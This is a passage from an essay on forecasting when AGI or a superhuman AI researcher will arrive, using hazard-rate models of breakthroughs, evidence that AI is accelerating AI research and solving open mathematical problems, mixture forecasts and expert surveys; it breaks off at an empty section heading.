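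Li and colleagues conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right conditions, while funding, infrastructure and collaboration affect how and when they happen. One of their examples is Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931, which Alonzo Church reformulated in 1936 and Alan Turing in 1937, using different methods. Another is Linus Pauling and Robert Corey's mistaken three-stranded model of DNA, which James Watson and Francis Crick rejected in 1953, as did Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling.

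The measure makes it possible to search millions of papers, but it is loose. Two papers can replace the same earlier work without making the same discovery. They may also not be independent. Watson, for example, had seen an X-ray photograph from Franklin and Gosling's work before he and Crick finished their model. Li and colleagues' own results also suggest a lack of independence. If many researchers each had a small, separate chance of making each discovery, the number of discoverers would follow a Poisson distribution, in which very large groups are extremely rare. Li and colleagues instead found a long tail, both in their own data and in three other collections, including Merton's. Some ideas attract many discoverers, but we can't infer much from them about how replaceable the discoverers of other ideas were.

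"How and when" is also exactly what a forecaster needs to know, and an inevitable discovery can still come decades late. Suppose that n teams work independently and each has the same yearly rate r:

Average wait for the discovery = 1 / (n × r)

Average further wait until another team would have made it = 1 / ((n − 1) × r)

With six teams and a rate of 2% a year each, the discovery takes 8.3 years on average, and the runner-up would have needed another 10 on average. The chance that the runner-up finishes within a year of the winner is 9.5%. Otherwise, the remaining teams usually read about the discovery and stop looking, so nobody learns how long they would have taken. Lists of near ties therefore make discovery dates look more fixed than they are.

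Some ideas were possible long before anyone had them, and nobody else was close when someone finally did. In another passage that (Roughly) Daily quotes, Potter cites the historian Joan Bromberg on the maser, a device for amplifying microwaves that led to the laser. Its scientific and technical ingredients had existed for decades before Charles Townes combined them. Potter suspects that such delays are common, though he isn't sure.

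### How far the Transformer's date could have moved

Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented the Transformer two years earlier, given what researchers already knew. By Patel's account of the argument, many researchers before 2017 had identified attention as a way to spread training over more hardware and carry information across longer texts. Translation systems had combined attention with recurrent networks since 2014. The remaining step was to rely on attention and drop the recurrence.

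In *You Could've Invented Transformers*, the writer Gwern proposes a tutorial that would build up to the transformer in logical steps from very simple language models, so that the design no longer seems to have "dropped out of the sky". Such a reconstruction can show that a series of steps to the design existed. It is weaker evidence that anyone would have taken those steps by 2015, because its author already knows which of the many possible next steps will work. The design's importance beyond translation was even harder to see, and Rush doubted having foreseen it.

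An earlier Transformer would also have had a smaller advantage at first. With compute growing 4.1-fold a year, a Transformer introduced two years earlier would have had about a seventeenth of the compute, and its advantage over the LSTM would have been roughly 25- to 35-fold instead of 77-fold, according to Gundlach and colleagues' curves. By 2023, everyone would have had the design for years in either case, so the head start might have made little difference to the best models.

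A later date would have mattered more, but growing compute limits the damage from a missing idea if the old method still works:

Delay to a milestone = the shorter of (time until somebody else finds the idea) and (log of the efficiency gain / log of yearly growth in compute)

The second limit for the Transformer's 352-fold gain is the roughly four years calculated above, if developers could have trained LSTMs at that size. An insight in the strict sense has only the first limit, and its date could vary by decades, as the maser's apparently could have.

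### Whether past jumps predict the next one

Even if jumps come at irregular times, the recent past might help predict the next one. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, tested this on electronic components, which have far better records than ideas in AI. They used about 1.74 million product listings from the distributors DigiKey and Mouser to track properties such as the clock speed of memory chips. For each property, they followed the level that only the top 1% of each year's products exceeded, and recorded an advance when that level rose more than about 26% above its previous high.

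Progress was very uneven. In 29 properties selected for close study, 49 of the 63 bursts of progress lasted a single year. Over three-year periods that began with an advance, that first advance accounted for an average of 79% of the total improvement.

They then tried to forecast advances in 204 properties for each year from 2005 to 2023, using only data from earlier years. Their basic model used four facts about a property's own history, including recent gains and the time since the last advance. A larger model added 20 facts about products on sale, competing manufacturers and progress in related properties. The additions made the forecasts worse in 15 of the 19 years and lowered the AUC by 0.042 on average.

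The larger model was also badly overconfident when it gave a raised chance of an advance:

| Forecast range | Average forecast | How often an advance followed | Number of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30% | 24.0% | 10.7% | 122 |
| 30–40% | 34.6% | 10.0% | 40 |

Advances occurred in 262 of all 2,393 cases, or 10.9%. The properties with raised forecasts were therefore no more likely than average to advance.

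Even the basic model was slightly less accurate than a constant forecast of that average, 10.9%, although nobody could have known the exact average in advance. The constant forecast would have had a Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, of 0.0975, where lower is better. The basic model scored 0.0980 and the larger model 0.1048.

After allowing for slow changes in the overall rate, M'Hamdi and Jeong also found no clear sign that a property's chance of advancing rose or fell with the time since its last advance. A constant yearly rate would produce the same result, but with only 109 complete gaps between advances, the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

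Component catalogues differ from AI research. A jump in a catalogue may reflect when a manufacturer released a product, and a 26% gain is much smaller than a year of progress in AI. The forecasting failure is still a reason for caution about raising the yearly rate of AI breakthroughs because investment is rising or more laboratories are competing. Both factors seem relevant, but so did the 20 extra facts about components, and a forecaster who ignored those facts would have done better.

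## Adjusting the rate when research effort grows and AI does the research

AI companies now use AI for a growing share of their research, a far bigger change than another competitor or a larger budget. To account for it, a forecaster must drop the assumption that breakthroughs arrive at a constant rate.

### Adding up a changing rate

The constant-rate formula uses rate × t, which is just the sum of the yearly rates. When the rate changes from year to year, the forecaster can use the sum itself:

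P(arrival within t years) = 1 − exp(−(rate in year 1 + rate in year 2 + … + rate in year t))

At a constant rate of 0.1 a year for three years, the yearly rates sum to 0.3 and the chance of arrival is 26%. If the rate doubles each year, the sum is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.7 and the chance is 50%.

| Yearly rate, starting at 0.1 | Within 3 years | Within 10 years | Median wait | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
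| Constant | 26% | 63% | 6.9 years | 23 years |
| Grows 10% a year | 28% | 80% | 5.5 years | 12.5 years |
| Doubles every year | 50% | Over 99.9% | 3.0 years | 4.5 years |
| Halves every year | 16% | 18% | Never | Never |

A rising rate mostly shortens the long tail. If the rate doubles every year, the median date comes about four years earlier and the 90% date more than eighteen years earlier. If the rate halves every year, the yearly rates add up to less than 0.2, which leaves an 82% chance that the discovery never comes.

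### Why more research may not raise the rate

Research effort can grow enormously without speeding anything up. Nicholas Bloom and three other economists showed this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), where they split the growth of a technology into two factors:

Growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020) examined computer chips, whose density had doubled about every two years since the early 1970s. By the time of the study, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had at the start. Research productivity had therefore fallen about 18-fold, which cancelled out the extra effort.

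For AI software, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, use the same kind of equation as the earlier forecast for a compute slowdown, with research effort in place of experimental compute:

Growth rate of software quality = constant × (research effort)^λ / (software quality)^β

Here λ sets how much extra effort helps, and β is again how quickly ideas get harder to find. The values used, 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, come from a 2026 working paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*. With these values, each doubling of software quality halves the growth rate if research effort stays the same. Effort has to rise by about 65% per doubling to keep the growth rate steady.

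If AI does all the research, doubling software quality also doubles research effort. The growth rate is then multiplied by 2^1.40 / 2^1.01, or 1.31, so progress keeps accelerating. This happens whenever λ is larger than β, but progress slows down if λ is smaller, even with AI doing all the research. The ratio of λ to β is 1.39 in the working paper, but one estimate has a 90% range of 0.73 to 2.09, so the evidence allows either outcome.

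Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and compute matter equally:

Rate of finding improvements = constant × √(research labour × compute for experiments)

Ten times as much labour with the same compute then produces improvements only 3.2 times as fast.

These equations describe a series of improvements, most of them small. To apply them to a single missing idea, a forecaster has to assume that whatever speeds up these improvements also speeds up the search for that idea. On that assumption, ten times the labour would raise the rate from 0.1 to 0.32 a year, and the chance of finding the idea within three years from 26% to 61%. If compute weren't a limit and the rate rose tenfold, the chance would be 95%.

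### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is a useful test of the assumption because forecasters already had a rate for its open problems when AI began to solve them. In *A beginning for mathematics*, the mathematician Daniel Litt (September 2026) recalled that AI systems could not reliably add two numbers in 2023. By 2025 they had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and by the time he wrote they were resolving major open questions on their own. Litt found it hard to imagine the trend lasting another year, but expected it to.

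The first of that autumn's three best-known results concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down in finite time. OpenAI's AI showed that it can if a smooth external force acts on the fluid. Li, Gao and colleagues point out that whether it can without a force is a separate question. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar prize for the problem. Its official statement of the problem allows a force, and the institute described the problem as apparently settled. According to Patel, the AI took 88 hours.

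In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot posed in 2002. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximations is about as hard as finding the exact answer. The proof is the clearest evidence that AI can come up with something new. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said its construction is completely new.

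People had a larger part in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted a four-page announcement and a formal proof of 17 million lines (Pagel, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, 2026). Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A computer can check that every line follows from earlier ones, but the check doesn't show which lines contain a new idea.

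Earlier forecasts gave little warning of these solutions. Hilbert had hoped to see the Riemann hypothesis proved, but the proof came 83 years after his death. The conjecture half-life implied that each problem had a 0.59% chance of being solved in 2026. It also implied a 13% chance that the Unique Games Conjecture would be solved within the 24 years it took, and a 14% chance that the Navier–Stokes problem would be solved within 26 years of becoming a prize problem.

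Three famous successes can't supply a rate by themselves. The Clay Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems are a fairer sample because the institute chose them in 2000. By the end of 2025 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture, in 2003. Adding together the years for which each of the seven was open gives about 157 problem-years:

Yearly rate to the end of 2025 = 1 / 157 = 0.0064

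That is very close to the 0.0059 from the much longer list of conjectures. In 2026, Navier–Stokes and Riemann were solved in about 5.6 problem-years, assuming that no other prize problem is solved in December:

Yearly rate in 2026 = 2 / 5.6 = 0.36

At that rate the half-life is under two years. The estimate rests on only two solutions, so its 95% range is wide, from about 0.04 to 1.3. Even the bottom of that range is about seven times the old rate and gives a half-life of 16 years.

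The century-scale half-life therefore describes how long people took to solve such problems and is a poor forecast for well-stated problems that AI can now attempt. The new rate may fall even if AI keeps improving, because the four remaining prize problems could be harder than the two that AI helped to solve.

### Proving and asking questions

A higher rate for mathematical proofs is good evidence about AI research only if the two kinds of work are similar. Patel argues that they are, and that AI research suits today's systems even better. AI is very persistent and can connect ideas from many neighbouring fields. In mathematics, these strengths produce answers to conjectures, but mathematicians mainly want understanding. AI companies mainly want methods that work, so if an AI tries thousands of small changes and finds one that makes training more efficient, the company benefits even if nobody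 can explain why it works.

He has shortened his own forecast as a result. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November he thought AI as good as the best human AI researchers was a couple of years away, and possibly a couple of months. He expects automated research to compress so much progress into one year that AI will match the best experts in every field by 2030, perhaps as early as 2027.

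The argument depends on whether a computer can score AI research as reliably as it can check a proof. Cindy Wu objected in a comment that most of the work in building AGI is turning vague goals into measures that AI can't cheat. Patel replied that researchers already have good measures, including how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He added that a method developed for one task often helps with many others, as the Transformer did.

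Patel's examples answer part of the objection. If a system learned any new game as quickly as a person does, it would clearly have overcome an important limit, and researchers could recognise this without knowing in advance how the system worked. But an AI guided by a score can also turn away from a good idea. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that an idea that helps only with a lot of compute may look useless in the small experiments where an AI would first try it.

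The most developed objection comes from Ord's August 2026 essay, *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*. He argues that choosing what to prove is at least as important to mathematics as proving it. There are more possible statements the length of one journal line than there are particles in the observable universe, so even a machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond would get nowhere by trying them all. Human mathematicians somehow go straight to the interesting ones, and Ord sees very little evidence that AI can do the same. He adds that nobody has a good way to score questions, which makes it hard to train AI to ask good ones.

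Ord considers new fields even more important, and gives geometry in more than three dimensions as an example. He thinks someone could have explained its key ideas to Euclid in an afternoon, yet nobody thought of them for another two thousand years. An idea with a median wait that long would have a yearly rate of about 0.00035. Even if the search became a hundred times faster, the chance of finding the idea within ten years would be only about 30%. This exaggerates the difficulty, since very few people did mathematics for most of those centuries, but it shows how slowly an idea can arrive when nobody is looking for it.

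Bessis (2026) takes a similar view of mathematics in *The fall of the theorem economy*. He quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston, who said that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves.

The autumn's proofs came after Ord's essay, but they don't refute it, because people had posed all three problems. Patel makes the good point that AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem without being able to ask deep questions, so AI research might not need that ability either. If the missing ideas are better answers to questions that AI researchers already ask, such as how to make a model learn from fewer examples, AI's record in mathematics is a reason to greatly raise the yearly rate at which we expect them to arrive. It is a much weaker reason if researchers have yet to find the right question. Ord allows that AI could very quickly learn to ask good questions.

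### How much faster Anthropic is improving its models

AI companies have published many figures on how much they use AI. According to Patel, the heaviest 10% of AI users among OpenAI's researchers used about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of summer 2026 and over $7,000 by the end of August. Li, Gao and colleagues caution that such figures measure activity. Agents can run many more experiments without research going much faster.

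METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a more direct attempt to measure the speed-up. Over 11 weeks, a small team studied internal test results for released and unreleased models, along with data on training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

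*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the result, but thought other factors had probably mattered more than AI in late 2025. The estimate also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which AI already does best.

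Outsiders can't check the most important part of the reasoning. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, notes that the redacted material includes the reasons for attributing most of the current speed-up to AI. METR accepts no payment for such work, but Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that AI companies give it access to their models, which it also uses for its own research.

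Progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures as early as April, and attributed it to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. Human researchers could have made that change in training without AI's help.

If METR is right about the doubling, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Suppose compute and better algorithms normally contribute equally to progress, and compute keeps growing at its old pace. Algorithms then have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed, since 1 + 3 is twice 1 + 1. In Cotra's model with fixed experimental compute, improving algorithms three times as fast takes nine times (3²) as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find as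 researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra tentatively estimates that researchers now work about ten times as fast. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12.

A forecaster who extrapolates a trend can easily include a lasting change of pace. A milestone that was four years away at the old pace would be two years away at twice that pace, and 3.1 or 1.3 years away at the ends of METR's range. Adjusting a forecast for a missing idea is harder, because faster progress on well-defined tasks may not speed up the search for that idea. If the rate of finding it tripled along with the rate of algorithmic gains, from 0.1 to 0.3 a year, the chance of finding it within three years would be 59%, compared with 26% if the rate didn't change.

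### The AI Futures Project's November revision

Lifland and colleagues revised their forecasts five days after METR published. They estimated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, or about 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 = 1.74). This was five months ahead of their *AI 2027* scenario. The AI Futures Model had failed to predict it. Less than three months earlier, even the model's most aggressive version, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of so large a speed-up by November below 4%.

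Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Ryan Greenblatt had also expected a smaller speed-up, of 1.15 to 1.3 times, in 2026.

In August Kokotajlo had given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Now all the forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They reached this view with several methods:

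| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that employees report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

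To get the last date, the forecasters ran the model with many different inputs and discarded every run in which AI had not sped up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. This is a reasonable way to use new evidence if the model is sound and only its inputs were uncertain, but it won't repair a model that failed because its structure is wrong. The forecast also then depends on combinations of inputs that the forecasters had recently considered very unlikely. When they required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, the dates moved later because the remaining runs had slower growth.

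Several of the methods rely on data from Anthropic over the same few months, so their close agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they warned that their modelling might contain errors. They had some possible explanations for the model's failure but had reached no firm conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worried that some people were overreacting.

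### Evidence and arguments for a slower pace

Google DeepMind, by contrast, had reported in October that it found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet …*, 2026). Its internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its model Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

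The following month, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave an account closer to Anthropic's. In an interview covered by The News International in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. He may have meant gains after the October measurements, or AI may have helped without pushing progress above its earlier trend. The October report is better evidence about pace because it compares progress with an earlier rate. Together with METR's result, it suggests that the speed-up varied a lot between companies in autumn 2026.

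Ege Erdil doubts that the speed-up will feed on itself for long. In the debate that Patel published, he gave a 10–20% chance that the runaway loop, with fixed compute and roughly fixed outside data, would happen within three years. The loop would have to continue through many tenfold improvements to produce ten years of progress in six months, and Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak for anyone to be confident that it would. His median date for full automation is 2040.

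Kokotajlo replied that the companies are close to automating the whole research process, which he thinks is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027. He expects AI researchers to remove remaining weaknesses, such as needing so much training data, fairly quickly after that. METR's result supports the first part of his case better than the second, because it shows that AI can speed up research while people still direct it and compute is still growing. Erdil's doubt is about what happens when compute stops growing and the easy improvements are gone.

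### How uncertain the date is if progress accelerates itself

Even if the loop works, its timing depends on when the next ideas arrive. Li, Gao and colleagues worked out how much uncertainty this adds. In their model, AI does all the research, and each new idea multiplies the quality of AI software by the same factor. Ideas arrive randomly, at a rate that stays constant between ideas. The rate rises after each idea because better software does research faster.

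Suppose each idea doubles software quality and the first takes 4.5 months on average. With λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, each wait is on average 0.763 times as long as the one before:

Average total wait = 4.5 + 3.4 + 2.6 + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.763) = 19 months

After that time the equation gives infinite software quality, which only means that it has stopped describing anything real. But since most of the improvement comes just before that point, it serves as a rough date for an intelligence explosion. The next table shows how the date varies with the size of the ideas, when the initial pace of progress is the same:

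| Each idea improves software by | Average wait | 90% range | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months | Almost zero |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 0.7% |
| 100% (doubling) | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 14% |
| 900% (tenfold) | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 20% |

The date is fairly predictable if progress comes from many small ideas, because their random waits average out. With only a few large ideas, one slow idea can delay everything, and a lucky start can bring the date forward a lot. For a given average wait measured in units of the first wait, a mixture of large and small ideas makes the date less predictable than ideas of equal size. This matters because Gundlach and colleagues found that two ideas accounted for most of the algorithmic gains they could explain.

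Large ideas also make acceleration harder to notice. Li, Gao and colleagues imagine an observer who sees every idea arrive and must decide, with at most a 5% chance of error, whether they are arriving at a constant or increasing pace. If each idea improves software by 1%, the observer needs 130 ideas, which takes 6.6 months on average and leaves about 10 months before the explosion. If each idea doubles the software's quality, the observer needs nine, but they take 17.3 months and leave less than two months. Real observers would do worse, since they can't see every idea or be sure which ones matter.

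Uncertainty about the ratio of λ to β can matter more than the random timing of ideas. In this model, the explosion never happens if the ratio is 1 or less. The ratio has a 74% chance of being above 1 if its distribution matches the published range of 0.73 to 2.09. In a simpler version without random waits, the median time to the explosion when the ratio is above 1 is about 17 months, but 15% of these cases take more than five years because the ratio is only slightly above 1.

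The dates are illustrative. The model leaves out compute and data, both of which Erdil thinks could stop the loop, and keeps λ and β fixed as the software improves. It assumes AI does all the research from the first day, although people still direct most of it. The width of the range depends on the typical size of an idea, which nobody has measured. The model also assumes that ideas start helping as soon as they arrive, although training a new AI model can take months. When Li, Gao and colleagues added a fixed delay before each improvement could help with research, software quality no longer became infinite. Growth could still be extremely fast. With a three-month delay, the total number of doublings would eventually double about every six months.

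The model also assumes that every idea gets easier to find as AI improves. Suppose the loop needed one idea before it could start, and better software didn't help to find it. If that idea arrived at a constant rate of 0.1 a year, the average wait for it would be ten years, compared with 19 months for everything after it.

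## Combining the models into one forecast and checking it

A forecaster who can't tell whether AGI needs a conceptual breakthrough can make a forecast for each possibility and average the two, weighted by how likely each is. Statisticians call the result a mixture. The forecaster has to estimate how likely it is that existing methods will be enough, when AGI would arrive if they are, and when it would arrive if they aren't.

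### Mixing two branches

Suppose a forecaster puts 60% on a compute branch, in which AGI needs no new insight, and 40% on an insight branch, in which it needs exactly one. In the compute branch, the trends give a 70% chance of AGI within five years. In the insight branch, the idea arrives at a rate of 0.1 a year, so the chance is 1 − exp(−0.5), or 39%. Then:

P(AGI within 5 years) = 60% × 70% + 40% × 39% = 58%

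If the insight branch needs two ideas instead of one, the gamma model lowers its 39% to 9%, and the total falls to 46%.

The weights change the total only moderately, though people argue about them a lot. Putting 20% on the compute branch gives 45%, and putting 80% on it gives 64%. The weights matter more if the missing idea is hard to find. At a rate of 0.01 a year, the insight branch has only a 5% chance within five years, and the same two weights give 18% and 57%.

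Forecasters should average the models' probabilities for each date rather than their median dates. For example, if the compute branch spreads a 70% probability evenly over the first five years and another 20% over the next five, its median wait is 3.6 years. Davidson's calendar-year rule has a median of 369 years. The weighted average of these medians is about 150 years, but the weighted average of the probabilities reaches 50% after about eight years.

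### Updating when AGI does not arrive

If five years pass without AGI, both branches lose weight, and the one that made the wait look less likely loses more:

Compute branch: 60% × 30% = 18%

Insight branch: 40% × 61% = 24%

New weight on the compute branch = 18 / (18 + 24) = 43%

| Years without AGI | Weight on the compute branch | Chance of AGI in the next five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 58% |
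| 1 | 59% | 57% |
| 3 | 54% | 55% |
| 5 | 43% | 51% |

A year without AGI hardly changes the forecast, so waiting is a slow way to find out which branch is right. Other evidence can shift the forecast faster. If a new result is twice as likely when no insight is missing as when one is, the odds in favour of the compute branch double from 60:40 to 120:40. Its weight rises to 75%, and the five-year chance of AGI rises to 62%.

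### When the branches share causes

Money, chip supply, government limits and AI that does research would affect both branches. This complicates the forecast in two ways.

Even if existing methods are enough, somebody might find a new idea that gets to AGI sooner. If the two routes were independent, the chance that at least one worked within five years would be 1 − 30% × 61%, or 82%, and the forecaster's total would rise from 58% to 65%. But conditions that help one route usually help the other. Suppose good and bad conditions are equally likely:

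| Conditions | Compute route works | Insight route works | At least one works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 95% | 60% | 98% |
| Bad | 45% | 18% | 55% |
| Average | 70% | 39% | 76% |

Each route's average is the same as before, but the chance that at least one works is 76% instead of 82%, because the two routes tend to fail together. That lowers the total from 65% to 61%.

The other complication is that what forecasters should conclude from a wait depends on the conditions during it. After five years without AGI, the weight on the compute branch should fall to 16% if conditions were good, but only to 50% if they were bad. The 43% above is right only if the forecaster doesn't know which they were. For example, Lifland and colleagues made their November forecasts on the assumption that nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI development. If governments impose a long pause in 2027 and no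 superhuman AI researcher appears that year, that would not test their model.

### Allowing for errors that nobody has found

The mixture assumes that at least one branch is roughly right. Forecasters know from experience that their models contain mistakes they haven't noticed, and many adjust the output to allow for this.

When the AI Futures Model came out in December 2025, Eli Lifland's inputs gave a median of late 2030 for an Automated Coder. He moved it to mid-2032, mainly because of unknown errors and the chance that a shortage of data, which the model left out, would slow progress. He also moved the date by which he was 90% confident it would arrive from 2062 to 2085. He did this partly because the same adjustment had worked before. The group's earlier model had given December 2028 for a similar milestone, but he had said 2030, and by late 2025 he thought 2030 looked closer to the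 truth.

Daniel Kokotajlo added a year to the model's dates and widened the range on both sides. He gave 9% to an Automated Coder by the end of 2026, and 6% to there still being no AGI in 2050. He noticed that the model clashed with his own sense that the milestone was less than five years away, but decided his intuition was probably the one at fault. (The group's later updates list both December medians as slightly earlier.)

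Both men shifted their medians later, but evidence from 2026 led them to move them earlier, and by August both medians were earlier than the unadjusted model's. Kokotajlo would have done better to trust his intuition. An unknown error can make a model's forecast too late as easily as too early, so it is safer to widen the range in both directions, as Kokotajlo partly did.

Past revisions give a rough idea of how wide to make the forecast's range. Lifland's median for AI that outperforms top experts moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2033 in July and 2035 in November. A year later, he and his colleagues put the probability of its arrival before 2028 at 35–65%. An adjustment of a year and a half looks small compared with these revisions.

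A more explicit method is to reserve some weight for the possibility that the whole model is wrong, and to give that possibility a forecast of its own:

P(arrival) = (1 − error weight) × P(from the model) + error weight × P(from the fallback)

Sevilla and Erdil's rule gives a 7% chance of AGI in the next five years after 70 years of waiting. With that rule as the fallback and an error weight of 20%, the mixture's 58% drops to 48%. The effect on the chance of a very long wait is much larger. If AGI is certain by 2050 under the compute branch, the mixture gives about a 4% chance that there is still no AGI then, and adding the fallback raises this to 18%. Most of the probability of a very long wait therefore comes from the fallback, so it deserves as much thought as the model. This fallback also only moves the forecast later, which was the wrong direction in 2026.

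### Expert surveys as a source of weights

The weight on the compute branch is the hardest number to justify, and people often take it from a survey, usually the one published in March 2025 by AAAI, a scientific society for AI researchers. In it, 76% of respondents said that scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI (AAAI, 2025). Van der Weij writes in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* that 67% of the 475 respondents worked in academia and 19% in companies.

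The question was about scaling alone, and it covered all current approaches, not just LLMs, though people sometimes shorten the result to "most experts think LLMs won't become AGI". A researcher who expects AGI to come from more compute and steady small improvements holds the compute-driven view, but could still answer "unlikely" because scaling alone leaves out the improvements. So the 76% includes an unknown number of people who would put themselves in the compute branch.

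A share of people is also not the same as a probability. Suppose those who answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely" meant 15% on average, and everyone else meant 70%. The average probability that scaling is enough is then 76% × 15% + 24% × 70%, or 28%. If the first group meant 30%, the average is 40%. With those weights on the compute branch, the five-year chance of AGI is 48% or 52%, compared with 58% before. Even a forecaster who takes the survey at face value should therefore lower the total by only six to ten points, if the missing idea arrives at a rate of 0.1 a year.

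Since then AI has helped to prove famous conjectures, and coding agents have improved abruptly, mostly through approaches that developers were already using when the survey came out, if Wiblin's explanation is right. This is what one would expect if existing methods could still improve a lot, though none of it is AGI and the majority may still turn out to be right. A forecaster who uses a weight from March 2025 without adjusting it is ignoring 21 months of evidence.

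Newer surveys mostly ask for dates. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), Tetlock and Karger introduced LEAP, a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make monthly forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's answers from April and May 2026. AGI here meant a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

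The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. If that happened, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. These years leave out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't come this century. Including that chance puts the overall median, the date by which the experts think AGI is as likely as not, at roughly 2057. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, also gave 80%, and a median year of 2047.

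The panel's shorter-range forecasts quickly became dated. The median expert predicted that AI would complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% success by the end of 2026. METR reported a result of 3.1 hours on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

### How much the wording matters

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of this kind, covering 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The combined answers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When the question was instead when people could build machines to do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply, the 50% date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second milestone should arrive no later than the first, but the answers put it 69 years later.

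Answers also depended on whether the survey asked for the chance by a given year or the year by which the chance would reach a given level. Answers on other topics varied with the question too. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report in the journal version that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each survey respondent supplied three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts then had to fit a complete curve to each respondent's three points and combine the curves, and both steps involve judgment. For example, if five researchers give AGI by 2040 a chance of 5%, 10%, 10%, 60% and 90%, the mean is 35% and the median is 10%. Both are fair summaries, but a forecaster who needs a single weight would get very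 different results depending on which one they used.

Sometimes the mistake is in the reporting. LEAP asked its experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress, and the average answer was 23%. The first version of the report presented this as a 23% probability of rapid progress. After critics objected, the Forecasting Research Institute restored the original wording, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*. The expected share of the panel can differ greatly from the probability that a majority chooses the scenario. If every expert is sure that 23% of the panel will choose rapid progress, none of them thinks a majority could choose it.

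Surveys are therefore better for showing how widely informed people disagree than for supplying a weight. In the 2022 survey, the date for the first version of Grace and colleagues' question was 2060, and it moved 13 years by the next survey.

### Who has been accurate lately

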